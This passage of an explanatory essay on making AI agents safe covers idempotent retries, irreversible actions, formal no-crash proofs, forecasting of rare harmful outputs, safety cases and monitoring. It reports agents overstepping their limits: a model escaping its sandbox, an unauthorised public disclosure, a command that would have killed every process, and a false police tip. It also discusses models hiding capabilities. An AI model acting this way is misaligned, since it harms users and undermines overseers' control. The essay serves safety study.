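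One example is the train ticket whose confirmation page never loads. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique code that the shop attaches to each purchase. If the same code arrives again, the service returns the first result instead of charging the card again, so the agent can safely retry without knowing whether the first attempt went through. This fails if the agent restarts the purchase, because the shop will then attach a new code.

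A data migration, in which a company moves its records from an old database to a new one, is more complicated. Suppose an agent stops after copying 600,000 of a million customer records. If customers are still using the old database, an engineer can delete the copy and start again. If the company has already switched everyone to the new database, 400,000 customers have no records there. Switching back would restore those records but lose every order placed since the switch. At 50 orders a minute, taking ten minutes to decide adds 500 orders to that loss. In that case, finishing the migration may be safer than stopping.

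| Situation | If the agent stops | If it tries to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment form filled in but not submitted | No harm | Nothing to undo |
| Payment submitted, no confirmation | Nobody knows whether the traveler has a ticket | A refund may be possible, perhaps for a fee |
| Migration half done, customers on the old database | No harm | Delete the copy |
| Migration half done, customers on the new database | Some customers have no records | Recent orders are lost unless someone copies them back |
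| Message sent to a stranger | Too late | A correction may help, but the stranger has read it |

Undo works when the system has kept the earlier state and nobody outside has acted on the change. Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, but a transaction can't include an email or a booking in another company's system. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission its model had made, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. The disclosure probably hurt nobody, because it was a useful training method, but a leaked list of patients would have been just as impossible to take back.

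How fast a failure happens also matters. OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is useful against a model that misbehaves for an hour but too slow for something like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. When an action is that quick, it is better to delay it, for example by having the cloud provider hide a deleted volume for a week before erasing it.

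An agent can also do damage while trying to recover. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model's commands were hanging, and it issued one that would have shut down every process it had permission to shut down. By luck, that command timed out as well.

Asking a person makes most sense when the next action is irreversible, the instructions are unclear and waiting does little harm. In the migration, the agent should ask before the switch, because stopping to ask halfway through leaves customers without records until somebody answers. The person can be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus, and frequent questions make careless answers more likely. Suppose one session in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, and a monitor stops 90 percent of those sessions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, it will stop 90 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Someone who has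 approved a hundred harmless sessions in a row may not look closely at the next. OpenAI says it made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Proving that a program cannot crash

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, including those no tester has run. For example, a program might print a list of names by keeping a position i, which starts at 0. As long as i is smaller than the length of the list, the program prints the name at that position, adds 1 to i and repeats. The position is never negative, because it starts at 0 and only grows, and the program checks the upper limit before each read. So it never reads outside the list, however long the list is.

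Three billion names could be a problem because, if the computer stores i as a signed 32-bit number, i jumps to a large negative value after about 2.1 billion. A real proof therefore needs a precise model of the machine and may need a limit on the size of the input.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. The proofs cover 239 of the entry points for these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For any input under 64 MB, the proofs establish that the compiled program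 exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could try only a negligible share of them.

While working on the proof, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to patch some of them before the proof would work. A computer can check every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The effort such proofs take seems to have changed most. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, once took 20 person-years.

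The guarantee applies only to a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most laptops and servers use other chips, which run different compiled code. The guarantee also covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and only those entry points.

Above all, a proof covers only the property proved. A library that reads 03/04 as 3 April when the railway means 4 March will exit normally and return the wrong date. Every program involved in the PocketOS deletion may have worked as its developers intended. Engineers could prove more relevant properties, such as that a payment tool never charges twice for one order number, or that a cancellation tool never touches another customer's account. It's much harder to see how they could prove that an agent cancels the ticket the user had in mind, because "had in mind" has no formal definition.

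### Estimating failures that no test has shown

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test runs without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At a million customer runs a day, that would mean 300 failures a day, though the true number may well be much lower. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take about three million test runs without a failure.

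This calculation uses only whether each run failed, but a test with no failures contains more information than that. Language models generate text partly at random, so a request that got a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a request gets a harmful answer on any one try its elicitation probability. They measured it either by sending the same request many times or, with less computation, by using the model's word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to give one particular harmful answer. Two requests that both got safe answers can have very different elicitation probabilities, much as two cars can both avoid a collision, one by 20 metres and the other by 20 centimetres.

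Often a few requests account for most of the risk, and the more requests a model receives, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this worsening tends to follow a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. For large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ C / nᵏ

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then use the formula for much larger n. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which TNO suggested for extreme cut-ins. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test and the other two are forecasts:

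| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

One in a million is 10⁻⁶ and one in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4 in size, when the number of requests grew tenfold. In the forecast, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The developer has seen no harmful answers, but should expect 100,000 requests to include one that produces such an answer about once in 60 tries, and anyone who finds that request can repeat it.

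The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third of the method's forecasts of the worst request were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72 percent of the time.

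They also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is the case a developer most needs to forecast. A model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly may still act differently when it has real tools.

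The experiments extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test contained, while popular models receive billions a day. Jones and colleagues think the method would work at that scale, but this is hard to check. For agents it would also be expensive, since one run may last hours and engineers would have to repeat it many times. The method also can't forecast how often a model will do something, such as submit false tips to the police, unless someone has thought to measure it.

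All these estimates assume that real use resembles the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study cases where it doesn't. OpenAI's long-running model needed an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. If each of 10,000 clean runs had lasted half an hour, none could have included that escape, and the bound of 0.03 percent would not cover it.

### Safety cases and the watching that follows

Developers of an agent that does varied work have to combine several kinds of evidence, which they can do in a safety case like those in the UN's new driving regulation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents.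 In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases and began requiring one review before staff can use a research model and another before its release.

OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) likewise describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

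Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* illustrates such an argument. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and supports its conclusion with eight claims. Among these are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

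Another of the eight claims is that the company's threat modeling is sufficient, meaning that the company has thought of the important ways a catastrophe could happen. This is a claim of completeness, as it would be for a scenario catalog. So a safety case still needs a good list, but it shows critics where the argument depends on one.

METR, the outside evaluation group, examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agree, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but they base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public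 version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not remove anything. It deserves some credit for publishing the criticism, but a review that needs the company's permission is a weaker check than a review by an approval authority.

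Limited capability is a good reason to think a system is safe, as low speed is for self-parking cars. But an AI model's limits shift with each new version, while a car's speed limit stays the same through software updates. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access, again found the catastrophic risk low. It also judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A safety argument based on limited capability has to be made again for every stronger model, and will eventually stop working.

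Monitoring is meant to catch failures that the argument did not cover. OpenAI gave its long-running model to a limited number of staff, saw failures that its tests had not captured, and paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. This is good evidence that the repairs work on known failures, but much weaker evidence that they would work on new ones.

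A limited release also means fewer failures while the developer is still learning. At a failure rate of 0.03 percent, a thousand runs a day produce a failure about every three days, while a million produce 300 a day. Having fewer failures helps only if somebody notices them, and Anthropic was slow to notice the false murder tip.
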